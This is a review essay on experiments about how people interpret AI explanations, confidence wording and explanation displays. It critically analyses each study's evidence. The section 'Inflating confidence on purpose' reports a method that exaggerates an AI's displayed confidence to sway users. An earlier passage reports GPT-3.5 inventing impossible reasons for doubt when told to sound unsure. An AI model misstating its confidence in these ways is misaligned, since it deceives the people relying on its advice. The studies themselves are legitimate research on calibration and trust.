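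In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, Genc, Ahsen and colleagues (2025) studied both the AI's confidence and people's own. In spring 2019, 4,302 online workers each judged whether one sentence from a radiology report described something normal or abnormal. One such sentence was "No evidence of erosion in the incus and malleus" (small bones in the ear). Some workers saw no AI prediction, some saw the prediction alone, and some saw both the prediction and the words that had most influenced it, such as "normal" and "clear". For each sentence, the researchers used the majority answer of three workers.

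The explanations roughly doubled the odds of a right answer when the AI's confidence was low, and made almost no difference when it was high. The abstract has this reversed, which contradicts the published regression results. Explanations also multiplied the odds by 1.9 for sentences that people found hard to judge, and by about 1.2 for the others. Neither contrast is strong evidence, because comparing the published estimates for low and high confidence gives p-values of roughly 0.12 for the AI's confidence and 0.28 for people's own.

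These results don't show that people can weigh their own confidence against an AI's. Genc and colleagues do not describe showing workers the AI's confidence, and they estimated each worker's self-confidence by averaging the ratings of other workers who had judged the same sentence without AI. That average indicates how hard the sentence was, but it may not match how confident a particular worker felt. Each worker also judged only one sentence, so nobody could learn from experience.

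### Confidence in words

People who ask a chatbot a question usually see no score and have to judge its confidence from its wording. The model also has a kind of internal confidence, which is the probability it assigns to each possible answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared this with the confidence readers infer from the text. Their 301 participants each saw 40 questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM2 or a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Some participants saw versions reworded to sound more or less sure.

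When people read the models' normal explanations, they were much worse than the models at separating right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence and about 0.59 to 0.60 for people's estimates. On multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated how often the models were right. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. People who expected the accuracy they were used to would have overestimated the models here, but that wouldn't explain why they were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

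Wording strongly affected people's estimates, which were lowest when explanations began "I am not sure", higher for "I am somewhat sure" and highest for "I am sure". Longer explanations also raised people's estimates but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones (AUC 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement of confidence).

A model told to sound unsure may also invent reasons for doubt. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts have the same velocity after they collide and stick together. When told to sound unsure, it wrote that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

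Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence, by keeping only the judgments for which it happened to match. In these, people's estimates were closer to the truth and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But no participant saw wording that always matched, so this doesn't show whether people would learn to rely on it. People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. They knew too little to improve on the models, and when they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the models on those questions.

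People can rely on similar phrases at different rates. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), they relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". The published percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could be only four judgments. Still, a developer can't assume that readers will take "pretty sure" to mean a particular number, such as 80%.

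Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I’m Not Sure, But*, tested such phrases on 404 people, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could look things up online. Most of them also saw answers from an invented AI search engine, half of which were wrong. For some people, a random half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but"):

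| AI answers shown | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| Without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Half with a first-person hedge | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Half with an impersonal hedge | 77.6% | 67.9% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced people's agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy, compared with answers without hedges. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not significant. People who saw no AI answers did best, but the AI was wrong far more often than a useful search engine would be.

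The hedges seem to have worked mainly as a general warning. In the first-person group, people answered correctly almost as often when the AI's answer had no hedge (73.6%) as when it had one (75.7%). Kim and colleagues had placed the hedges at random, so people could not use them to learn which answers were more likely to be wrong. People searched the internet more often when they saw a first-person hedge (34.1% of the time, compared with 23.0% without one), and searching can correct a mistake whether or not the hedge was warranted. The group was also less willing to use the system in future, so a developer who adds hedges everywhere may drive people away.

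### Inflating confidence on purpose

If people give good advice too little weight, a system could get better results by exaggerating its confidence. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this on four tasks: dating paintings, recognizing American cities, detecting sarcasm and predicting incomes. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the advice as another mark on the same scale, and could then move their own mark. The "AI" was the average answer of earlier participants. It was right about 80% of the time, which participants knew, and was fairly well calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.074.

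With the original advice, people's accuracy rose from 64–73%, depending on the task, to 74–77%. They would have been more accurate if they had always followed the advice, but they changed their response only about half the time.

The researchers trained small neural networks to predict how people would react to advice, then used them to find a better way to display it. They converted the advice to log-odds, A, multiplied its size by one number, α, and added another, β:

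shown log-odds = sign(A) × (α × |A| + β)

The recommended answer stays the same, but its displayed confidence can change. For example, if α and β were both 1, advice with 60% confidence would appear as 80%. Vodrahalli and colleagues report that the modified advice led to better final decisions than calibrated advice. They acknowledge that this method can mislead people and don't recommend it in practice.

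Exaggerated confidence can help only where the AI's advice is better than the person's own judgment, and it may also depend on people not noticing the exaggeration. Participants were never told whether individual answers were right, so they could not discover that the confidence was inflated. People who received feedback in Li and Steyvers's study learned to discount an overconfident AI within 50 trials. Inflated scores could therefore stop helping as people gain experience with them, and people might keep discounting the scores after developers correct them.

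## Where do non-experts go wrong, and does expertise protect against it?

Feedback can teach people to trust an overconfident AI less, but people who read explanations at work rarely find out whether they read them correctly. In experiments, many people skip the explanation or take its presence as a sign of quality. Those who study it often overestimate how much they have understood, and they tend to interpret it to fit what they already believe. Training in machine learning and expertise in the subject both change which of these mistakes people make, but neither prevents all of them.

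### Skipping the explanation

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked online workers to predict whether 15 Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out, based on data such as grades, family background and debts. Participants gave a first answer, saw an AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer. The AI was correct about 73% of the time. Of the 283 people in the analysis, 72 saw only the suggestion. The others also saw how much each piece of data had counted toward the suggestion, shown by highlighting, a bar chart or a text.

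In the second of two rounds, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer inside one explanation. Among people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% did not follow the instruction. Some may have read it and ignored it because it made no sense, but the timings also suggest that people read little. In 44.8% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice.

People's accuracy still rose from 65.5% before the advice to 72.3% after it. These figures include people who saw no explanation, so they don't show that a glance at an explanation is enough. Anyone could have gained by sometimes following an AI that was right more often than they were. Always accepting its suggestion would have given about 73% accuracy.

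People also skimmed more when the AI agreed with their first answer. They took about half as long over their final answer in those cases, and the hidden instruction was in a case where the AI agreed with everyone. Skipping the explanation when the AI agrees saves time, but it defeats one purpose of having a person check the AI. If the AI's mistakes and the person's were unrelated, about one in six of the answers they agreed on would be wrong (0.27 × 0.345 ÷ (0.27 × 0.345 + 0.73 × 0.655)). A person could catch such a mistake by reading the explanation if it revealed a bad reason.

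### Taking an explanation as a sign of quality

An explanation can also impress people who don't understand it. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024), in *The Who in XAI*, showed videos of three robots to 96 students on a university AI course and 83 online workers with no knowledge of AI or programming. The robots had to fetch food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. They made the same moves and differed only in the text they displayed. One displayed a reason for each move, one only stated the move ("I will move right"), and one showed a row of unlabeled numbers.

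The numbers were Q-values, estimates of the future reward each possible move will bring. The robot takes the move with the highest Q-value, so the numbers show which move it will choose but not why.

The students found the robot with numbers harder to understand than the one that announced its moves, but they ranked it as more intelligent. The online workers preferred the announcing robot on the four other qualities they ranked, such as friendliness, but not on intelligence. One worker considered the numbers a sign of intelligence because they were incomprehensible. The robots behaved identically, so the numbers could not be evidence that one was smarter.

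The two groups trusted the numbers for different reasons. Some online workers associated numbers with precision. Many students assumed that an algorithm must have produced the numbers and that they could use them to find faults, even though they couldn't say what the numbers meant. A few students worked out that each number stood for a move and that the robot made the move with the highest number. This would have let them predict its next move, so some confidence in the numbers was reasonable for them. But nobody had to predict or repair anything, so the experiment measured impressions rather than skill.

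### Feeling that one understands

Psychologists use the term "illusion of explanatory depth" for people's tendency to believe they understand something complicated until they have to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil described it in 2002, after finding that people rated their understanding of devices and natural phenomena lower once they had tried to explain them. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) adapted this procedure to an AI that predicted whether borrowers would default on a loan.

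Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, with the predicted risk for each. The explanations came from SHAP, a widely used attribution method that divides a prediction among the inputs:

predicted risk = average risk + contribution of input 1 + contribution of input 2 + …

The average risk was 32%. Having three or more dependents, for example, might lower that figure by 7 percentage points for a borrower. The display colored cells red if they raised the risk and blue if they lowered it.

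Such a sum is exact for one borrower but can mislead people about others. Suppose that half of all borrowers are self-employed and half live in the countryside, independently of each other. A model predicts a 60% risk for borrowers who are both and 20% for everyone else, so the average is 30%. SHAP calculates an input's contribution by adding the inputs in every possible order and averaging how much that input changes the expected risk. For a self-employed borrower in the countryside, learning either fact first raises the expected risk from 30% to 40%, and learning the other raises it to 60%. Each fact therefore contributes 15 points, the average of 10 and 20. A reader might add 15 points to the average risk and conclude that a self-employed borrower in the city has a risk of about 45%, but the model predicts 20%.

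Forty people took part with a researcher present, and 107 did so online on their own. They explored the explanations, described in writing how the AI worked, took a prediction test and then saw their results. After each stage, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7:

| Stage just completed | With a researcher | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Studied predictions without explanations | (not included) | 4.33 |
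| Explored the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Described the AI in writing | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Took the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Saw their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions, and guessing would give an average of 1.9 right answers. People with a researcher present averaged 2.85, and people online averaged 2.66. Writing a description led the first group to lower its self-ratings, but the online group hardly changed its ratings until it saw the results. The online group's final rating was lower than the one it gave before seeing any explanations.

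These results show that many people overestimated themselves, but the ratings may exaggerate by how much. Chromik and colleagues defined a 4 as understanding which inputs matter more than others. A person could know that and still fail to place a borrower's risk within the right fifth of the scale, as six of the questions required. Everyone saw explanations before the test, so the experiment can't show whether they improved people's predictions. It adds to the evidence that self-ratings are a poor guide, which Baer and colleagues also found when their heatmaps were inaccurate.

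### Fitting the explanation to a belief

Six of Chromik and colleagues' participants thought aloud as they explored the table. When an effect contradicted something they believed, such as that people with fewer dependents are a lower risk, they looked for a simple story to remember it by. One said that self-employed people in rural areas were high-risk and that this made no sense. Stories like this often left out another input, such as gender, that also affected the prediction. Some participants assumed that an effect must always run in the same direction, and called the AI illogical when it didn't. Six people are too few to show how common these habits are, but the habits would help explain the low test scores.

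Spillner and colleagues have broader evidence that people hold on to their first answers. When the AI's answer differed from theirs, people were less likely to switch to it if they had spent longer on their own answer. The extra time didn't justify this reluctance, because it hadn't made their answers more accurate. First answers were right 65.4% of the time when people took less than two seconds and 64.6% when they took more than 20. The researchers suggest that people became attached to choices they had thought about for longer.

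### Expertise in the subject

Experts can check an explanation against better-founded beliefs. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting radiographers’ interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, studied 12 British radiographers with postgraduate training in writing diagnoses from X-rays. Each examined 18 sets of X-rays of arms, hands or shoulders. They first made their own diagnosis, then saw Grad-CAM heatmaps and finally the AI's verdict of normal or abnormal.

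The radiographers' majority opinion matched the AI's verdict on 26 of the 30 sets in the study. Individual radiographers fully agreed with the verdict in 147 of 216 cases (68%) and partly agreed in 46. They agreed much less with the heatmaps. In 22.2% of the cases where they had found something abnormal, the heatmap marked every place they had identified. It marked some of those places in 31.9% and none in 45.8%.

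Rainey and colleagues suggest that users may prefer a plain verdict to a heatmap, but their figures don't establish this. A person is much more likely to agree by chance with a yes-or-no verdict than with a location. The verdict figures also include normal X-rays, while the heatmap figures don't. And radiographers who said that a heatmap marked the wrong part of a bone may have read it correctly. The AI may have relied on the wrong area, or Grad-CAM may have shown the area too coarsely. In either case, the radiographers noticed a mismatch that a person without their training would probably have missed.

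The radiographers' expertise also made them hard to influence. Asked in 216 cases whether the AI's feedback would change their diagnosis, they answered "yes" twice and "maybe" 35 times. We can't tell whether they were right to resist it, because the researchers had no confirmed diagnoses and treated the majority opinion as correct. But the radiographers can't all have been right. On the six sets that all 12 examined, their agreement was only 0.23, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Some of them could have benefited from the AI's second opinion if it was accurate.

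The radiographers also trusted the AI more when it agreed with them, with correlations of about 0.5 for heatmaps and 0.3 for verdicts. This works well when the expert is right, but an expert who is wrong will trust the AI least when its advice would be most useful.

In other cases, experts defer to the AI too easily. The experienced birders in Morrison and colleagues' experiment often abandoned a correct identification when the AI's wrong answer came with matching photographs. The radiographers may have reacted so differently partly because they make such diagnoses for a living, whereas the birders were taking an online test.

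### Training in machine learning

Training in data science is not enough to keep people from taking model explanations at face value. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 to find out how they used two interpretability tools to look for common problems in data and models. The tools were SHAP and a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input so that people can inspect the curves. According to Chromik and colleagues' summary of the findings, the data scientists took the charts at face value and failed to use them effectively to uncover problems. Because Kaur and colleagues studied only data scientists, their results don't show whether training reduces these mistakes.

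Professional experience may change how people approach the tools. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, observed and interviewed 23 expert and novice data scientists. They found that curiosity drove the novices, while the experts cared about efficiency and were more cautious. Caution could protect people from believing a bad explanation, or it could just make them use explanations less.

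Spillner and colleagues' data allow a rough check on this, because they asked participants whether they had experience with AI. These are the shares of people who switched to the AI's answer when it contradicted their own:

| Participants | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI experience, all displays | 51.0% | 40.2% |
| AI experience, all displays | 47.1% | 32.3% |
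| No AI experience, text explanation | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| AI experience, text explanation | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| AI experience, bar chart | 53.0% | 59.0% |

Text explanations made inexperienced people follow the AI almost regardless of whether it was right. With text, experienced people were better at telling good advice from bad, but with bar charts they changed their answers slightly more often when the AI was wrong. Across all displays, they were less easily misled but also missed more good advice, so part of their advantage was general skepticism.

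The table is only suggestive. Spillner and colleagues found the pattern by exploring data they had collected for another purpose, and they did not test most of these differences. Participants reported their own experience with AI, which need not include any training in machine learning. Text and bar charts appeared only in the second round, which used a different AI from the first, so comparisons with the other displays may partly reflect the change of AI.

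The smallest of these studies, *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), compares novices and experts directly. Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues added three kinds of explanation, including a version of SHAP, to DashAI, a program for building models without writing code. Ten machine learning novices and ten experts used the program for about an hour. At least 80% of participants completed each task that involved explanations. Novices tended to rate the explanations higher than experts did, and experts more often found them incomplete or lacking in detail.

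A sample of twenty people is too small to establish even this difference. The researchers divided participants at the middle rating and compared how many novices and experts fell in each half, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.082). That p-value would fit a result in which seven of the ten novices and three of the ten experts were in the upper half. If ratings were unrelated to expertise, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would still occur about 18% of the time. The study's trust questionnaire was also unreliable, because answers that should have gone together often didn't (its consistency score was 0.60, and researchers usually want at least 0.70).

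A larger sample would have made the comparison of ratings more reliable, but it wouldn't have shown who read the explanations better, because the tasks required people to produce and analyze a chart, not to predict what the model would do. Abarca and colleagues also conclude that the explanations increased people's confidence in the system and their sense that it was predictable, but they can't know this because they had no comparison group without explanations.

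### Tools for specialists, or badly designed tools?

Expertise in machine learning doesn't reliably protect against these failures. The data scientists often misread the tools, and the AI students claimed they could diagnose faults with numbers they couldn't interpret. Specialists in machine learning may also lack the knowledge of the subject that let the radiographers notice a misplaced heatmap. Reserving the tools for specialists and giving everyone else a plain answer might have helped the inexperienced readers who were swayed by text explanations, but it wouldn't prevent the specialists' mistakes.

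Ehsan and colleagues blame non-experts' mistakes on design, arguing that developers tend to build explanations for people like themselves and that most explanation tools in use serve engineers rather than the people who rely on a system's decisions. Some evidence from simpler tasks fits this. When Borowski and colleagues asked experts and non-experts to match photographs to a unit of an image network, the two groups did about equally well.

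Better design does not fully solve the problem either. Chromik and colleagues built their loan table for people without technical training, because earlier research had found that even machine learning experts struggled with SHAP's standard charts. They used a familiar spreadsheet layout, tested it on ten people first, and let participants change a borrower's details to see the effect. People still got fewer than three of eight predictions right. The model combined seven inputs in ways that cannot be seen in a list of separate contributions, and Chromik and colleagues doubt that people will ever be able to correctly predict models this complex.

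There is therefore more reason to fault the tools' design than to restrict them to specialists, but some models may be too complicated for any display to make them predictable. Few of these studies gave specialists and non-experts the same explanations and then tested how well both groups could predict the model. A decisive experiment would run that test with both the standard display and one designed for non-experts, and would include people who know the subject but not machine learning. If the new display closed the gap between the groups, the old design would be at fault. If every group still did badly, the problem would be the model or the kind of explanation.

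## Which displays and lessons make explanations easier to read?

Redesigned displays have helped people predict a model's output or estimate a price while the display was on the screen. There is much less evidence that people keep the benefit after the display is removed. The clearest case of people keeping a benefit involved a chatbot that told them which conclusions a chart could not support, but they were tested within minutes.

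### A formula in plain view

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a simple model with a visible formula is easier to work with. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its size and distance from the subway, and the same predicted price. The conditions differed only in whether the model used two of the facts or all eight, and whether the display showed the weight of each fact.

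The two-fact model added $1,000 to its predicted price for each square foot and $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see these two weights predicted the model's output best. People who saw the eight-fact model's weights did worst on average, behind even those who saw no weights. Multiplying and adding eight numbers is tedious, and one of the weights lowered the price for each additional room, which may have looked like an error.

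The weights stayed on the screen during the test, so a good prediction required only arithmetic. In a pilot for a later experiment, however, participants guessed each apartment's price before seeing the model or its prediction. Those who had seen the two weights with earlier apartments made guesses closer to the model's prediction, and the researchers suspect that they had memorized the weights. Two round numbers are easy to remember, but the evidence is indirect because participants were estimating the real price rather than predicting the model's output.

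People who saw the two weights were better at predicting the model's output, but they did not use the model better. They followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model with its weights hidden, although everyone would have done better on ordinary apartments by accepting the predictions.

The visible weights also made one kind of mistake harder to catch. The last apartment in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the two extra bathrooms raised the model's price by $700,000. People who saw the weights corrected this inflated price less than people who didn't, and this held in a second experiment that cut all prices to a tenth. The number of facts the model used made no clear difference. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the evidence was mixed.

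Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. The formula may also have made the high price look justified, because people could see how the model reached it. The formula did help the researchers, who noticed its large weight on bathrooms and used that to design the apartment that exposed the model's weakness. But they were looking for a flaw, while the participants were pricing one apartment after another.

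### Making people look at the case first

In the third experiment, about 1,000 people estimated all 12 prices before they learned that a model would help them. They then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. This time, people who saw the weights corrected the model's predictions for the odd apartments about as well as people who didn't.

The researchers also measured how far people moved toward the model:

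weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

If someone first guesses $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million, their weight of advice is 0.5. This measure did not differ significantly between the simplest open model and the eight-fact model with hidden weights. Labeling the hidden model "Human Expert" made no significant difference either.

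Deciding first may have made people look at each apartment more carefully, but the experiment can't test this because everyone in it decided first. The experiments also differed in which number people could see while making their final estimate, and people tend to stay close to a number they can see. In the earlier experiments, it was their guess about the model's prediction, and in the third, it was their own first estimate.

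The fourth experiment removed both numbers and tested a warning. Half of the 800 participants saw a red message on two apartments, saying that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and that they should take it into account. Among participants who didn't get the message, those who saw the weights once again corrected the model less than those who didn't. People who got the message moved further from the model's price, and the difference between the displays was no longer significant.

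A warning like this is easy to add, but someone has to identify the unusual cases first, and the researchers suggest training a second model to do that. Both odd apartments came with the message, so the experiment can't show whether people who had seen one warning would have noticed the next odd apartment without one.

Other researchers also favor designs that interrupt hasty decisions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos called these designs "cognitive forcing functions" in 2021 and concluded that they can reduce overreliance. Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable recommendation*, watched 16 doctors and pharmacists check prescriptions with a mock-up of an AI tool, then had eight other doctors help redesign it. Their recommendations include friction, meaning small obstacles to a quick decision, and support for training. They had not yet tested whether these measures work.

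An interface that forces people to think can reduce overreliance without teaching them to read an explanation, so the benefit may end when the interface changes. Deciding first can also have a drawback, because people may become attached to their first answers, as Spillner and colleagues suggested.

### One counterfactual, drawn two ways

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would change the model's output. It usually gives one example, such as a slightly smaller house that the model would value at less. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, compared this single-point version with one that gives a range for each input. Their AI estimated the prices of Dutch houses from ten facts, and each explanation showed what would lower the estimate by €50,000. Here is an invented case in both forms:

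| | Living area | Garden | AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The house itself | 130 m² | 80 m² | €400,000 |
| Point counterfactual | 114 m² | 60 m² | €350,000 |
| Interval counterfactual | 94 to 114 m² | 40 to 60 m² | €350,000 or less |

The point version doesn't show how the AI would value a house with 105 m² of living space and a garden of 50 m². A complicated model may not always give a smaller house a lower value, though a reader might assume it does. The interval version covers this house, because the AI gives a low estimate for every combination within the ranges. Neither version shows what would happen if only the garden were smaller.

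The researchers assigned 236 online workers to one of four groups. One group saw no explanation, and the other three saw SHAP importance scores, point counterfactuals and interval counterfactuals, respectively. In the first round, for each of 20 houses, people saw the AI's price estimate and any explanation their group received, estimated the true price, and then learned it.

The interval group's estimates were significantly closer to the true prices than those of the group without explanations, but the gain was small, about 0.16 standard deviations on the scale the researchers used for their analysis. The gains for point counterfactuals (0.12) and importance scores (0.10) were not significant. However, the three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, so the other two may have helped almost as much as intervals, and the experiment does not support the researchers'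 claim that intervals are clearly superior.

Röber and colleagues interpret the gain as better understanding of the model. However, people could see the AI's estimate while they made their own. They tended to make larger errors when they relied on their own judgment than when they followed the AI, so anyone who stayed closer to its estimate would probably have improved without understanding the model better.

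The second round tested understanding more directly by hiding the AI's estimate and the explanation while people predicted its estimates for 20 new houses. The explanation still appeared after each answer, so by the last house, people in the three explanation groups had seen 39 explanations. Even with this practice, no group predicted the AI's estimates significantly better than another.

In the third round, people chose for each house whether they or the AI should make the estimate. The interval group chose the AI significantly more often than the group without explanations, except when three of the ten facts were missing. The intervals' remaining effect was therefore to make people more willing to rely on the AI. The researchers did not vary the AI's accuracy, so they can't tell whether people had learned when to rely on it.

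### A dashboard that shows what a chatbot assumes

A display can also leave out almost all charts and numbers from inside the model. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built one for LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open language model from Meta. It sits next to the conversation and shows the model's best guess about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, with a percentage for each. Every guess starts as "unknown".

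To obtain a guess, the software adds an unfinished sentence to the conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is". It then reads the model's 5,120 activations, x, at the end of that sentence and calculates a probability for each category, such as "adolescent":

p = σ(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ₅₁₂₀x₅₁₂₀)

The weights θ come from training on thousands of invented conversations, and σ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1.

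Nineteen people used the chatbot to get advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns of conversation, the dashboard's guesses about their age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. A wrong guess about the user could still correctly explain the chatbot's behavior. For example, the dashboard classed one man as a woman while the chatbot was recommending dresses to him.

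Users could also change a guess. The software then added a fixed pattern to the model's activations, and the chatbot answered again. One participant had asked for a 10-day itinerary in the Maldives. When he set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days. Three people received longer and more detailed answers after they set their gender to male. Nearly half of the participants found biased responses, including kinds the researchers had not expected.

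These discoveries suggest that people without training in interpretability can find real problems if they can test their hunches, though most of the participants came from science or technology. A single changed answer is still weak evidence about what the chatbot assumes. The researchers treated the four attributes as independent, so a pattern meant to signal low status might also have altered something else.

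Chen and colleagues asked people for their opinions but didn't test their understanding. Participants rated their desire to see the dashboard at 6.1 out of 7, and ten linked their trust in the chatbot to whether it had described them correctly. That is a doubtful basis for trust, because a chatbot that guesses someone's age correctly may still give bad travel advice. The study also can't show whether people who had used the dashboard would recognize tailored answers from a chatbot without one.

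### Text that explains the chart

Developers can add a written explanation to an existing chart. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol write such texts for seven displays, including SHAP and LIME charts and a heatmap of a circuit board. Each text described how to read the display and what it showed in that case. All 128 participants rated every display with and without the text, and the order of the two conditions was random.

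Agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. The gains were larger for people who had rarely used explanation tools. Only 75 participants passed all the attention and honesty checks, but their ratings rose by similar amounts.

Nobody had to answer a question about the displays or predict what a model would do. The researchers acknowledge that the texts may have produced an illusion of understanding, like the one Chromik and colleagues found with loan decisions. There is some support for this doubt, since people stayed only about 5% longer on pages with a six-part text than on pages without one, and the difference was not statistically significant.

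The texts also contained more than reading instructions. The researchers had told GPT-5.6 Sol to mention relevant improvements in accuracy, so the text for the circuit board reported that heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% in an earlier study. A reader who learns this could trust the prediction more without understanding the heatmap any better. The experiment shows that people like having such texts, but it provides no evidence that readers learn a skill they could use without them.

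### Learning what a chart cannot show

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) tested what people understood. They first interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about an AI that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. The participants saw three explanations of one applicant's score: SHAP importance scores, a counterfactual and a set of ICE curves. An ICE (individual conditional expectation) curve shows how an applicant's score would change if one input changed and the others stayed the same.

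People mostly read correctly what the explanations showed. When a question went beyond that, they rarely noticed and worked out an answer anyway:

- All nine used the ICE curves to rank the inputs by importance, for instance by taking the steepest curve as the most important.
- Seven assumed that the inputs changed in the counterfactual were the ones that had mattered most to the original score.
- Four used the importance scores to decide whether raising an input would raise or lower the applicant's score.

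Each inference can fail, even though it sounds reasonable. Suppose a model just adds up the effects of its inputs, and the curve for bills paid on time is steep, with the score rising two points for every extra percentage point. If this applicant and the average applicant both pay 90% on time, SHAP still gives the input a contribution of zero. Now suppose the score is highest for people with three loans, and an applicant has six. The number of loans may count against this applicant, yet a seventh loan would lower the score further.

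Showing all three explanations together did not reliably correct these mistakes, even though the display now included the right information. Some people used a second explanation to confirm a wrong conclusion they had drawn from the first. A chatbot that answered questions by showing a suitable explanation didn't reliably help either. One participant read the importance scores and still preferred to rank inputs by their curves, because nothing had explained why the curves couldn't be used that way.

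The researchers therefore changed the chatbot so that a language model checks each question against a prepared list of what the current explanation can and cannot show. If the explanation can't answer the question, the chatbot gives the reason and shows one that can. Ordinary software calculates the explanations, so the language model doesn't invent the numbers.

In an online experiment, 316 people each learned to read either importance scores or ICE curves. One group saw two example applicants with a short note on what the explanation meant. A second group also had to ask at least five questions about each applicant, using a chatbot that explained only the limits of the display. A third group used the full version of the chatbot. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, with the explanation in view but without the chatbot. The right answer to six of the questions was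 "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Help before the test | All questions, importance scores | All questions, ICE curves | "Cannot tell" questions, importance scores | "Cannot tell" questions, ICE curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short note | 49.3% | 40.1% | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that explained limits | 61.5% | 49.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Full chatbot | 76.0% | 72.0% | 65.7% | 60.6% |

The full chatbot did significantly better than the limited one on both kinds of explanation. Xuan and colleagues suggest that seeing an explanation that does answer the question makes the limits of the first one clearer.

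A person who chose "cannot tell" every time would have scored 60%, so the totals alone could reflect greater caution. The other four questions suggest that people had learned more than that. With importance scores, accuracy on those questions rose from 67.6% with the note to 80.4% with the full chatbot, and with ICE curves it rose by 13.4 percentage points. Someone who had only become more cautious would have done worse on them. (The published figures for importance scores don't quite fit together. The results for the two kinds of question imply totals of about 44% and 72%, not 49.3% and 76.0%, but the gain is about the same.)

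The experiment doesn't show that a conversation is necessary. People in the full chatbot group spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for those who got the note, and no group spent the extra time with an ordinary chatbot or a written lesson. The note explained what the display meant but apparently not what it couldn't show. A sentence such as "a steep curve does not mean that an input was important" might have prevented some of the mistakes. The researchers chose not to list every limit in advance because they thought people would struggle to tell which mattered, but they didn't test such a list.

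People kept the gain after the chatbot was removed, which hasn't been shown for the interval explanations or the written texts. They learned to read a type of chart, the ICE curve, which has the same limits whichever model it describes, so the skill might carry over to a new model better than knowledge of how one model behaves. But the test used the same credit model and came in the same short session, so it can't show whether people would apply the lesson elsewhere or remember it a week later.

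## Can people be taught where a model fails, and does the lesson survive a new model?

In a single session, people can learn descriptions of a model's typical failures, and in one experiment this helped them judge blurred photographs more accurately. Similar lessons about a language model did not help people answer exam questions, but they may have helped people predict when the model would be wrong. An update to the model can also make the lesson out of date. In one game, teams whose AI became more accurate but started to fail on different cases did worse than teams whose AI never changed.

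Onboarding is training that people get before they start working with an AI system. In these experiments, it concerns one particular model. It often consists of failure patterns, which describe groups of inputs that the model often gets wrong, such as "problems that involve dividing fractions".

### What people conclude from a single answer

Without any lessons, people judge a model by what they have seen it get right or wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 before-and-after judgments on questions from 79 tasks. When the questions were paired at random, people mostly didn't change their estimates, so the researchers used software to find pairs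 that were more likely to change them.

They also trained BERT to predict when people would revise an estimate. Across random pairs of questions, its average predicted chance of a revision was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. The difficulty of the questions sometimes seemed to matter. BERT predicted that a mistake on a basic question about color would make people doubt the model on a hard chemistry question, but that a right answer would change little.

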